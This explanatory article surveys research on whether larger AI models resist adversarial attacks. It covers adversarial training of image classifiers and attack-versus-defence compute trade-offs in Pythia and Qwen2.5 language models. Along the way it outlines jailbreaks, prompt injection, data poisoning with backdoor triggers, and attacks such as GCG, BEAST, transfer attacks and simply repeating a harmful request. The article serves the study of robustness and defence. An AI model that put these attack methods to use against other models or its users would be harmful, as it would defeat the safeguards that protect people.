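# Are larger AI models harder to attack? Model size, capability and adversarial robustness

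## What it means for a larger model to be harder to attack

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI model keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers showed in 2004 that such inputs could fool simple spam filters, and in 2013 that they could fool neural networks that classify images. Researchers now also study attacks on chatbots and the software agents that companies build on them. Developers keep training larger models, so it matters a good deal whether increasing a model's size also makes it more robust or whether robustness requires separate work.

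Models get better at most tasks as they grow. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Yet staff at the British government's AI Security Institute found a way around the protections of every leading model they tested for the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

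There is no general rule for whether robustness should rise or fall with model size. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) noted in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing, but get worse at a few tasks, such as answering questions about common misconceptions. Programs that beat the best humans at Go still lose to simple attacks. A larger model may recognise a trick that fools a small one, but it also understands more ciphers, rare languages and elaborate role-plays, and its developer may not have taught it to refuse harmful requests in all of them.

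### Three meanings of scale

"Larger" can mean that a model has more parameters, the values that training adjusts. It can also mean that the model was trained with more compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. More loosely, "larger" can mean more capable, as measured by the model's score on a general benchmark, a fixed set of test questions.

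Model size, training compute and capability tend to rise together, but models of similar size can differ greatly in training compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied two families of openly available models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The largest Pythia model has about 12 billion parameters and was trained on some 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 70 times as much compute. Capability can be even less closely tied to size, since a small recent model often outscores a large old one.

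Comparing models of different sizes within one family holds the architecture, and usually the training data, roughly constant, so a difference in robustness probably comes from size. Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish parameter counts, so studies of those models must compare them by capability or release date instead. Differences in how much effort each developer put into protection also affect these comparisons.

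### Training, and where an attacker can interfere

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, most of it from the internet. It acquires nearly all its knowledge and skills at this stage, including skills its developer would rather it did not use. In safety training, which comes next, people write or rank example answers, and further training on these makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests.

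In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model, collects the inputs that made it fail, pairs each with the correct response, trains the model on these pairs, and then attacks it again. Each round also includes ordinary training examples so that the model does not get worse at its normal task. This takes more resources than ordinary training because the developer also has to run the attacks.

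*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the usual vocabulary for attacks. The oldest type of attack it covers in detail is a small change to an image. An attacker alters a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier assigns it to another class. Researchers have also used physical objects, misleading road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers and face recognition systems with printed spectacle frames.

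A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between two of the model's behaviors, such as playing a role when asked and refusing harmful requests. Others put the request in a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training didn't include. Attackers can write jailbreaks by hand, search for them by computer or generate them with another language model. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a category of misuse, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single request.

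In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. Language models are vulnerable because they are designed to receive data and instructions through the same channel. Larger models are not reliably better protected. On the prompt-injection benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised OpenAI's GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%, and the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6%.

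Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Developers gather text from so many sources that an attacker can plant bad examples in it, for instance by buying a lapsed web domain that a published dataset still links to. If the planted examples teach the model to misbehave only when a certain phrase or pattern (the trigger) appears, the model has a backdoor. It behaves normally in tests that don't include the trigger.

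Attackers also differ in what they can see. In a white-box attack, they use the model's weights (its parameter values) or its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a commercial chatbot can. The most common white-box attack in research on language models is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It adds a string of tokens to a prompt, uses gradients to find promising single-token replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. The finished string usually looks like gibberish. White-box tests approximate the worst case. They also matter for closed models, because an attacker can develop a string on an open model and then try it on a closed one, which is called a transfer attack.

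### Attack success rate and the attacker's budget

Most studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targeted examples, on which an attack produces the intended failure. These two measures give very different numbers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies generally count goals rather than attempts, so a harmful request counts as a success if any attempt at it works, however many are made.

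Suppose two hypothetical models are each tested on 100 harmful requests, with ten tries allowed per request. The first model complies with every request on the first try, while the second refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100%. If only one try is allowed, the rate is still 100% for the first model but zero for the second. Both sets of figures are correct, but readers need to know how many tries were allowed to tell that the second model can be broken and that breaking it takes ten times as many tries.

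Real models answer with some randomness, so a request has a probability of succeeding on each try. If that probability is p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, although the attack itself has not improved. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in a published comparison on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. One method had scored 89% and GCG 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and GCG had one. With 392 tries, an attack with a 1% chance per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

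Sometimes an attacker can succeed just by repeating a request. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plainly worded harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023. It gave no harmful answers when asked once. After 100 repetitions of each request, it had given a harmful answer to half of the requests, according to their stricter automatic judge. The choice of judge matters as much as the number of attempts. Attacks that translated requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when the judge looked for a real answer. Many of the replies had just translated the request back into English.

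Stating the budget helps a great deal, but an average can still hide differences between requests. For requests for help with chemical weapons, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan lists the chance of a break within one attempt as 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every request had the same 1.4% chance, fifty tries at each would break about half of them. But if 1.4% of the requests always worked and the others never did, extra tries would gain the attacker nothing.

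Tries also differ in how much compute or money they take. In Nguyen and colleagues' GCG runs, each attack searched through about 128,000 candidate strings (250 rounds of 512) before the model produced the one response that counted. Compute or money is therefore often a better unit than tries. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses money and reports that, of four leading models under identical tests, two withstood the attacks and two were broken for under $300 each.

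Comparisons across model sizes also have to account for small models making more mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Before any attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 model that Howe and colleagues tested, with half a billion parameters, refused only about 56% of harmful requests, while the 14-billion-parameter version refused 98%. They therefore counted an attack as successful only on examples that the model had handled correctly beforehand, so that small models' ordinary errors would not count as a lack of robustness.

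### Four separate questions

To ask whether larger models are harder to attack is to ask at least four things:

1. Does size help when nobody has added a defence?
2. Does size make a defence work better?
3. Does each attack cost more on a larger model?
4. Does the attacker's bill grow faster than the defender's, or the other way round?

In the text classifiers that Howe and colleagues studied, extra size without a defence made models harder to attack on some tasks and had no effect on others. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to learn to resist attacks, but they still used more compute because each example takes more compute to process in a larger model. Whether adversarial training works better on larger models therefore depends on whether examples or compute are scarce.

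An attack that has to run the target model needs more compute per run when the model is larger. This is a real obstacle for an attacker with a fixed budget who uses GCG, which runs the model many thousands of times, but it does not make the model any better at refusing. Even a tenfold increase in compute per query matters little to an attacker who needs only a handful of queries. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that size gave strong protection against GCG but left the larger models nearly as vulnerable as the smaller ones to a prompt-based attack that uses little compute.

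Defending a larger model also takes more compute, so an increase in the compute needed per attack does not by itself show whether the attacker or the defender gains. That depends on which of the two amounts grows faster, and researchers usually compare the growth rates on a log-log plot.

### Reading a log-log plot

On an ordinary axis, equal distances add equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they multiply by equal amounts, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 stand evenly spaced. A log-log plot has two such axes, which suits quantities like compute that range over many powers of ten. If the points on it fall along a straight line, the two quantities follow a power law:

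y = c · x^s, or equivalently log y = log c + s · log x.

The exponent s is the slope of the line. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^s, and a tenfold increase in x multiplies y by 10^s.

Howe and colleagues plotted the defender's adversarial training compute on the horizontal axis and the compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate on the vertical axis. The attacker's success rate is the same at every point on a given line, so the slope shows how fast the attacker's compute must rise to maintain that rate as the defender trains more.

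| Slope | Attacker's compute when the defender spends 10 times as much | When the defender spends 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3 times as much | 10 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | about 32 times as much | 1,000 times as much |

If the slope is 1, the attack success rate stays the same when both sides double their resources. A slope below 1 favours the attacker, who can offset each increase in defence with a smaller proportional increase in attack. A slope above 1 favours the defender.

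The height of a line matters separately from its slope. Suppose two models have lines with the same slope of 0.5, but one line is ten times higher. At every level of defence, the attacker must spend ten times as much on the higher line, but as the defender spends more, the attacker's relative advantage grows at the same rate on both lines. So growth in model size could favour the defender even if every model's line has a slope below 1, provided that each larger model's line is far enough above the next smaller model's.

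A slope also compares how fast each side's spending grows, not how much it spends in total. A defender does adversarial training once and protects every copy of the model, whereas an attacker may have to spend again on each new target. Two sides with equal spending on the plot may therefore spend very different totals in practice.

Success rates need different treatment because they cannot pass 100%. Some studies convert them into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and plot those on a logarithmic axis. A rate of 50% becomes 1, 90% becomes 9 and 99% becomes 99. The distance from 90% to 99% on this axis is about the same as the distance from 50% to 90%, so a line can keep rising steadily while the percentage barely changes.

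## Image classifiers trained to resist attack at growing scale

Image classifiers have the longest record of experiments on size and robustness, partly because an attack on an image is easy to define. An image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255. The attacker may change every value by at most a fixed amount, usually written ε. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, the usual limit is 8 out of 255. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, it is 4 out of 255.

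Robust accuracy is the share of test images a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has searched for the most damaging permitted change to each one. Mistakes the model makes without an attack lower its robust accuracy, but they don't count in the attack success rates of Howe and colleagues. The main attacks are white-box.

The limit on how much an attack may change pixel values is a convention, and it excludes many changes that would not fool a person. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an attack that changes only hue and saturation but can reduce a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

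### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one formula:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. The attacker adds a change δ from the set S of permitted changes. L is the loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse, and E_(x,y) means the average over all images. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the permitted change to each image that makes the loss as high as possible. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst losses as low as possible.

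Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random permitted change and uses the gradient to work out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. It moves every value a small step in that direction, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, so an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to find a much worse change by trying again.

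### Width, depth and data

The same team argued that robustness needs a larger network than ordinary accuracy does. To classify a set of points, a network only has to draw a boundary between them. To resist attack, it has to draw one between the boxes of permitted changes that surround the points, which usually takes a more complicated shape. (A later theorem, the law of robustness, makes a related argument about parameter counts.)

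Mądry and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, starting with a very small network and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks that could learn the task from ordinary images gave the same answer to every image when trained on PGD-attacked images. As the networks grew, their loss on attacked images fell. On CIFAR-10, their best network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% after a 20-step attack.

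Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, adversarially trained ImageNet networks of 152 to 638 layers to test the effect of depth. They attacked each image for 2,000 steps, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255 and aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class. With about four times as many layers, robust accuracy rose only 4.5 points, from 42.2% to 46.7%. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, whereas the same increase in an ordinarily trained network added only half a point of ordinary accuracy. Depth therefore kept improving robustness after it had nearly stopped improving ordinary classification.

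Their experiments also show how much a weak test can overstate a model's robustness. One 152-layer network, trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, kept 56.2% accuracy against a 10-step attack but only 20.9% against a 2,000-step attack. Most later work uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, which the public leaderboard RobustBench also uses to rank models.

More training data also improved robustness, even when the added images had no labels. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, in a simple statistical model, robust classification takes far more examples to learn than ordinary classification. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the extra examples in this model need no human labels. They also trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, used it to guess labels for 500,000 unlabeled images, and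 then adversarially trained a new network on both sets of images. Robust accuracy reached 62.5%, against 55.4% for the best comparable method without the extra images, and accuracy on unaltered images rose too. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently found that unlabeled images gave over 95% of the benefit of the same number of labeled ones.

### Large classifiers without a defence

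The extra images alone did not make the network robust. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 images in ordinary training, the network scored 96.4% on unmodified images and 0% under attack.

Much larger datasets did not change this. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) compared networks pretrained on huge image collections with small networks trained only on ImageNet. The pretrained networks had similar or lower robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks became somewhat more robust with size, but only against a crude single-step attack.

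Xie and Yuille tried to make a network trained on clean images resist attack by retraining only its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside it, on attacked images. Its accuracy against the 2,000-step attack was still 0%. A network trained only on attacked images improved from 62.3% to 73% accuracy on clean images after similar retraining on clean ones. So features learned from attacked images are useful for clean images, but ordinary training does not teach a network the features needed to resist an attack, however accurate the network becomes.

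### Two attempts to price robustness

By 2023 the CIFAR-10 record stood at 71%, and the best models were often very large ones that industrial laboratories had trained at great expense. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much longer compute could drive the improvement. They trained 320 networks of a common type called WideResNet, with 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss function, the length of training and the number of attack steps, and gave some networks a million synthetic images. They then sorted the runs into 19 bands by training compute, took the most robust network in each band and fitted a power law:

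accuracy = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

With an exponent this small, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023. A network with 60% accuracy would reach about 61.4% with ten times the compute, and only about 64% with a thousand times. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to compute.

The exact curve is uncertain because it covers only a hundredfold range of compute, fits the points loosely (R² = 0.76) and is based on single runs. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, well short of the record at the time. When the team followed a published recipe that had given 63.58%, they got 59.92% and could not explain the difference. Networks trained with synthetic images also gained noticeably more from compute than those trained without them, so part of the curve's flatness may come from a shortage of data.

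Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, removed that shortage. They used image generators to produce up to 100 million CIFAR-10-style pictures for each dataset, so that a network in training rarely saw the same one twice. They trained WideResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and quality. With ten attack steps per image, each round of training took about nine times the compute of an ordinary round. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their fitted law is

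loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but both shrink slowly. Halving the first takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Since training compute is proportional to N times D, halving both takes roughly 370 times the compute.

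The last term, 0.48, is constant, so it sets a ceiling on accuracy. The team converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own runs (accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss), which puts the ceiling just under 90%. Poorer synthetic images lower this ceiling. With images from one of the team's better generators, the constant rises to 0.56 and the ceiling falls to about 84%.

The law indicated that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network of 79 million parameters on more data, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a point higher than the larger network. At a fixed training budget, extra size can make a classifier less robust because it leaves less compute for data. With a bigger budget and 500 million training samples, they set a new record of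 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images.

Further progress by the same route seems to require an impractical amount of compute. The team estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time, which is hundreds of millions of times the compute of their record run. The estimate could easily be off by a large factor because it extrapolates so far, and it applies to one type of network on one small dataset. But even if it were a thousand times too high, matching human performance would still be impractical.

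### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A ceiling below 100% might come from a weakness in the networks or a fault in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified and showed them to three people and to OpenAI's GPT-4. The three people then classified the original versions, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images.

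The team called an image valid if at least two of the four viewers named the right class, or if one named it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In some, the attack had blurred the object until no class was clear. In 39% of the invalid images, it had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most viewers gave the same wrong answer as the network. A change of 8 steps in 255 is evidently enough to turn a horse into another animal in a very small picture, so a classifier marked wrong on such an image may be describing it correctly.

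Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling from the fitted law. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain part of the network's shortfall from a perfect score, but the network still trails people by about 17 points.

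The close match between the two estimates of 90% may be partly luck. All three viewers belonged to the research team, and the attack had targeted the network rather than them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with human categorisation and found that the two can diverge, so the shared mistakes don't show that robust networks generally classify images as people do.

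### A billion parameters and a billion images

ImageNet had far more room for improvement. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) introduced a training recipe that raised robust accuracy 3.64 points above the 38.14% of the leading RobustBench entry at the time of submission. Before 2024, the largest models adversarially trained on ImageNet had about 200 million parameters.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) scaled adversarial training up to a model with a billion parameters and more than a billion images from the web. Most of the images had captions but no class labels, so the team trained the model to match each attacked image to its caption. The model reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous best.

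Training in stages kept the compute manageable. In the long early stage, the network trains on shrunken images and each attack takes only one step. A much shorter later stage uses full-size images and three-step attacks. In trials on a smaller network, halving the width and height of the early images cut the compute for that stage to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points.

The gains also extended to attacks that the model had not trained against. These attacks limit the total change across the image, measured by the ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, instead of the change to each colour value. Wang and colleagues' model scored 70.4% on the ℓ2 test and 46.7% on the ℓ1 test, 14.2 and 12.9 points above the previous best for models trained in the same way. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested chat models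 that take in images through a separate vision network, and found that they resisted image attacks better with one of Wang and colleagues' networks than with an ordinary one.

These results show that adversarial training can produce much more robust models than it did at the scales common before 2024. They do not refute the CIFAR-10 ceiling, because they come from a different dataset, with larger pictures and half the permitted change, and 71% is still well below 90%. Model size and training data grew together, so the 11.4-point gain is weak evidence of how much size alone contributed.

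A later study of CIFAR-10 separates the two better. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper, replaced the usual WideResNet with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They varied the model's size and the length of training, counted in epochs:

| Model | Epochs | Accuracy on untouched images | Robust accuracy |
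|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Large | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Base | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The larger model scored less than a point higher than the smaller one when training length stayed the same. Training the smaller model three times as long added slightly more, and the best result came from training the larger model for longer. Even the base model was slightly more robust than the WideResNet that held the earlier record, despite having a third as many parameters.

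The large model's 74.97% is the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in any of these studies, 1.26 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' result from the year before. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard under the standard limit, the newest of them from 2024. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached the highest figure on ImageNet, 71.54%, by using generated images and larger models. That is half a point above the 2024 result. An attacker who may change each colour value by only 4 steps in 255 can still make the most robust of these ImageNet classifiers wrong on more than a quarter of the test images.

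## Pythia and Qwen2.5: attack and defence compute compared across model sizes

Text has no exact equivalent of a small change to a pixel, because swapping a single word can change a sentence's meaning. Most studies therefore attack language models using people who try to talk the model into misbehaving, or programs that add a string to an otherwise unchanged prompt.

### Crowdworkers against three model sizes

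For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers to talk with chat models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and try to get them to say harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The team collected 38,961 attacks and used the workers' choices to train a separate model to score how harmless each reply was.

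Each model size came in four versions. The plain version had no protection. The prompted version began every conversation with 14 examples of a helpful and harmless assistant. The third version generated 16 replies each time and showed only the two with the best harmlessness scores. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of safety training that rewards a model for high-scoring replies.

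Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and only when measured by the harmlessness score. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. RLHF trains a model to raise the harmlessness score, so the trend may partly mean that larger models are better at getting high scores. The workers' ratings are also an uncertain measure, because when three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, they agreed little with each other or with the original worker (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The version that picked from 16 replies was the hardest to attack at every size, but often because it gave evasive answers.

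### Seven tasks and three attacks

Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Howe and colleagues tested many more, mostly on classification tasks, where failure is easy to define and doesn't depend on who is judging. For example, an attack on a spam filter succeeds if adding a few odd words to a spam email gets it through.

Howe and colleagues posted early results on Pythia in July 2024. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) then covered Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. The 2025 conference version added the Qwen2.5 family, a chat task and another attack. Pythia suits comparisons across model sizes because its developers trained every size on the same text in the same way.

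To turn a language model into a classifier, the team replaced its final layer, which scores possible next tokens, with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The team then trained each on up to 20,000 examples of one of six tasks. In Spam, the classifier judges whether an email is spam, and in IMDB, whether a film review is positive. In Helpful and Harmless, it picks the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. The other two tasks are artificial. In PasswordMatch, the classifier checks whether two passwords match, and in WordLength, it picks the longer of two words. Before any attack, every Pythia classifier was right more than 83% of the time. The chat task, StrongREJECT, is a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

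All three attacks normally add a short string to the end of the input. GCG, the gradient-based search, tries 128 candidate strings in each iteration and keeps the best. RandomToken tries random ten-token strings until one succeeds or the budget runs out. BEAST builds its string one token at a time from continuations that are likely under a language model, so the result looks less like gibberish. It would be hard to catch with a filter for improbable text, because BEAST raised the text's peak improbability in only two of 21 examples checked.

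### Size without adversarial training

On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, attacks succeeded more often against a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. These comparisons depend on the strength of the attack. The team had to choose a different number of iterations for each task because GCG broke nearly every example when given enough iterations.

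Some of the unevenness is due to chance. Pythia's developers trained each size only once, so one unusually fragile model can make its whole size look fragile. To gauge the effect of chance, Howe and colleagues took copies of the same model saved during the last 3% of pretraining and made a classifier from each. The classifiers' robustness varied so widely that the variation could outweigh a twofold difference in size, and sometimes a tenfold one. The Spam result spans a larger range of sizes, but it compares single training runs, so it is better evidence that increasing size doesn't reliably improve robustness than that it makes models less robust.

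The results are more regular when the attacker's compute varies. For most models, the attack success rate p followed a simple formula in the attacker's compute C:

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀ C + b

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The slope a measures how much the attacker gains from extra compute. If a is 0.5, using 100 times as much compute multiplies the odds by 10, which raises a 1% success rate to about 9% and a 50% rate to about 91%.

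Howe and colleagues measured C as a fraction of the target's pretraining compute. Compute for both pretraining and each attack iteration grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and every Pythia model was trained on the same text, so a given number of iterations takes the same fraction at every size. If a larger model is harder to break at the same fraction, the attack needs more iterations against it, not just more compute per iteration. The fractions for Qwen2.5 are less exact because the team had to estimate how much text each model was trained on.

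On most tasks, larger Pythia models did better by this measure too, and the attacker's slope was usually lower against them, but there were exceptions:

| Models and attack | Attacker's slope falls with size | About the same | Rises with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GCG | IMDB, Spam, Helpful, Harmless | PasswordMatch, WordLength | |
| Pythia, RandomToken | IMDB, Spam, Helpful, Harmless, PasswordMatch | | WordLength |
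| Pythia, BEAST | Harmless | | Spam |
| Qwen2.5, GCG | Spam | | |
| Qwen2.5, BEAST | Harmless | | Spam |

The table leaves out GCG on Harmless with Qwen2.5, where the larger models look harder to attack but their fitted lines have a steeper slope. On Spam, whether larger models are harder to attack depends on the attack method, so an advantage against one method may not hold against another.

The safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models improved with size on StrongREJECT. Their developer, Alibaba, had trained them to refuse harmful requests, whereas the Pythia classifiers had learned their tasks only from clean examples, and nothing in that training rewarded them for ignoring a strange string. A larger model can learn to refuse harmful requests more thoroughly, which would also explain why the largest Qwen2.5 model refused far more requests than the smallest even before any attack. A model that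 rarely refuses takes less work to attack. The RLHF models of Ganguli and colleagues fit the same pattern. But neither comparison isolates size completely. Alibaba may have trained its larger models more carefully, and Ganguli and colleagues used a larger scoring model to train each larger chat model.

### Rounds of adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attack. Each round went as follows:

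1. Attack 200 examples from the clean training set and add the results, with their correct labels, to a pool.
2. Put together 1,000 training examples, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest from the clean set. The first round has 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones. From the fourth round on, the proportions are reversed.
3. Train the classifier on these examples and save a copy for testing.
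4. Start again with a stronger attack. GCG ran for about 8 iterations per example at the start of training and 64 at the end.

Once the pool held more than 800 examples, the team favoured recent attacks and those that the classifier still got wrong. The team had to strengthen the attack over time because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped producing errors that the classifier could learn from. The smallest Pythia model went through 60 rounds and the largest through five. Accuracy on clean examples usually held steady or improved.

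In the 2024 version, a 12-iteration GCG attack on Spam initially succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the classifiers. After five rounds of adversarial training, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against all of them, and 1% of the time or less against the three largest. Howe and colleagues also compared the compute needed for adversarial training with the compute needed for a larger model. On IMDB, where size helped most, a roughly thousandfold increase in size cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to under 20%. Adversarial training cut it from 95% to 2% with less than 2% of the compute used for pretraining.

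Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but this did not save compute. A model with ten times the parameters uses ten times the compute per round, so if it needs half as many rounds, the total is still five times as high. A smaller model therefore takes less compute to protect, but a larger one may be more practical when attacked examples are scarce, for instance because experts write them by hand.

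In July 2024, the larger models seemed to settle at a higher level of robustness than the smaller ones could reach, but the team warned that the smaller models might catch up if they had the same compute. In the final version, with longer training, models of all sizes improved at similar rates. Larger models that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

### Attacks that differ from the training attack

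A developer can't train against every attack in advance, so it matters whether resistance to one attack carries over to others. Training against GCG still helped models of every size when the attack ran for 128 iterations instead of 64. It also helped them resist the weaker BEAST attack, though larger models gained no more resistance to BEAST than smaller ones.

Training on a weak attack and testing on a strong one gave conflicting results. In the early experiments, training against RandomToken made only the larger models more resistant to GCG, and Howe and colleagues suggested that these models had learned to ignore suspicious endings in general. In the final version, the smaller models benefited more, and attack success against them fell from above 95% to below 75%. The team's new explanation was that small models can learn a simple rule from random strings, whereas large models need harder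 examples to improve. The results may conflict because the early tests used only 10 iterations of GCG and the later ones used 128.

Larger models had a clearer advantage when the attack string was moved. The classifiers had only trained on strings at the end of the input. When the attacker put the string 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. The model size needed depended on the task. Half a billion parameters were enough on Spam, but not on Harmless, which is much harder.

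No model of any size reliably resisted the string when it came at the very start. That test used only one run per model because it takes far more compute. A model can reuse its work on text that comes before a change, so it has little to recompute when the last few tokens change but must process the whole input again when the first ones do. The classifiers had evidently learned something tied to where the attack usually appeared. Larger ones could apply it further from that position, but in these tests not as far as the opposite end of the input.

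### The attacker's bill and the defender's

For their log-log plot of the two sides' compute, Howe and colleagues measured what GCG needed per input for a 2% success rate against each saved copy of a classifier. The points for each model size form a roughly straight line, so the attacker's compute A grows with the defender's compute D as

A = k · D^s

where s is the slope of the line and k sets its height. In the 2024 version, which used a 5% threshold, some tasks and sizes came out roughly at parity (s close to 1). In the final version every slope was below 1, which favours the attacker. The team plotted the lines without printing fitted values of s, so it is hard to say how far below 1 they are.

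Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.8. A model with a billion parameters has had 10¹⁷ FLOPs of adversarial training, and an attack takes 10¹³ FLOPs per input. If the defender uses ten times as much compute for adversarial training, the attacker needs 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as much per input. The defender's compute then rises from 10,000 to about 16,000 times what the attacker uses on one input.

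The defender could instead put the extra compute into protecting a model with ten times the parameters, for the same number of rounds. Each round and each attack iteration then takes ten times the compute. The outcome depends on how many iterations the attacker needs against the larger model:

| Case | Defender's FLOPs | Attacker's FLOPs per input | Defender's spending divided by attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
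| Original model | 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ | 10,000 |
| Same model, ten times the adversarial training | 10¹⁸ | 6.3 × 10¹³ | about 16,000 |
| Model ten times as large, same number of iterations | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 10,000 |
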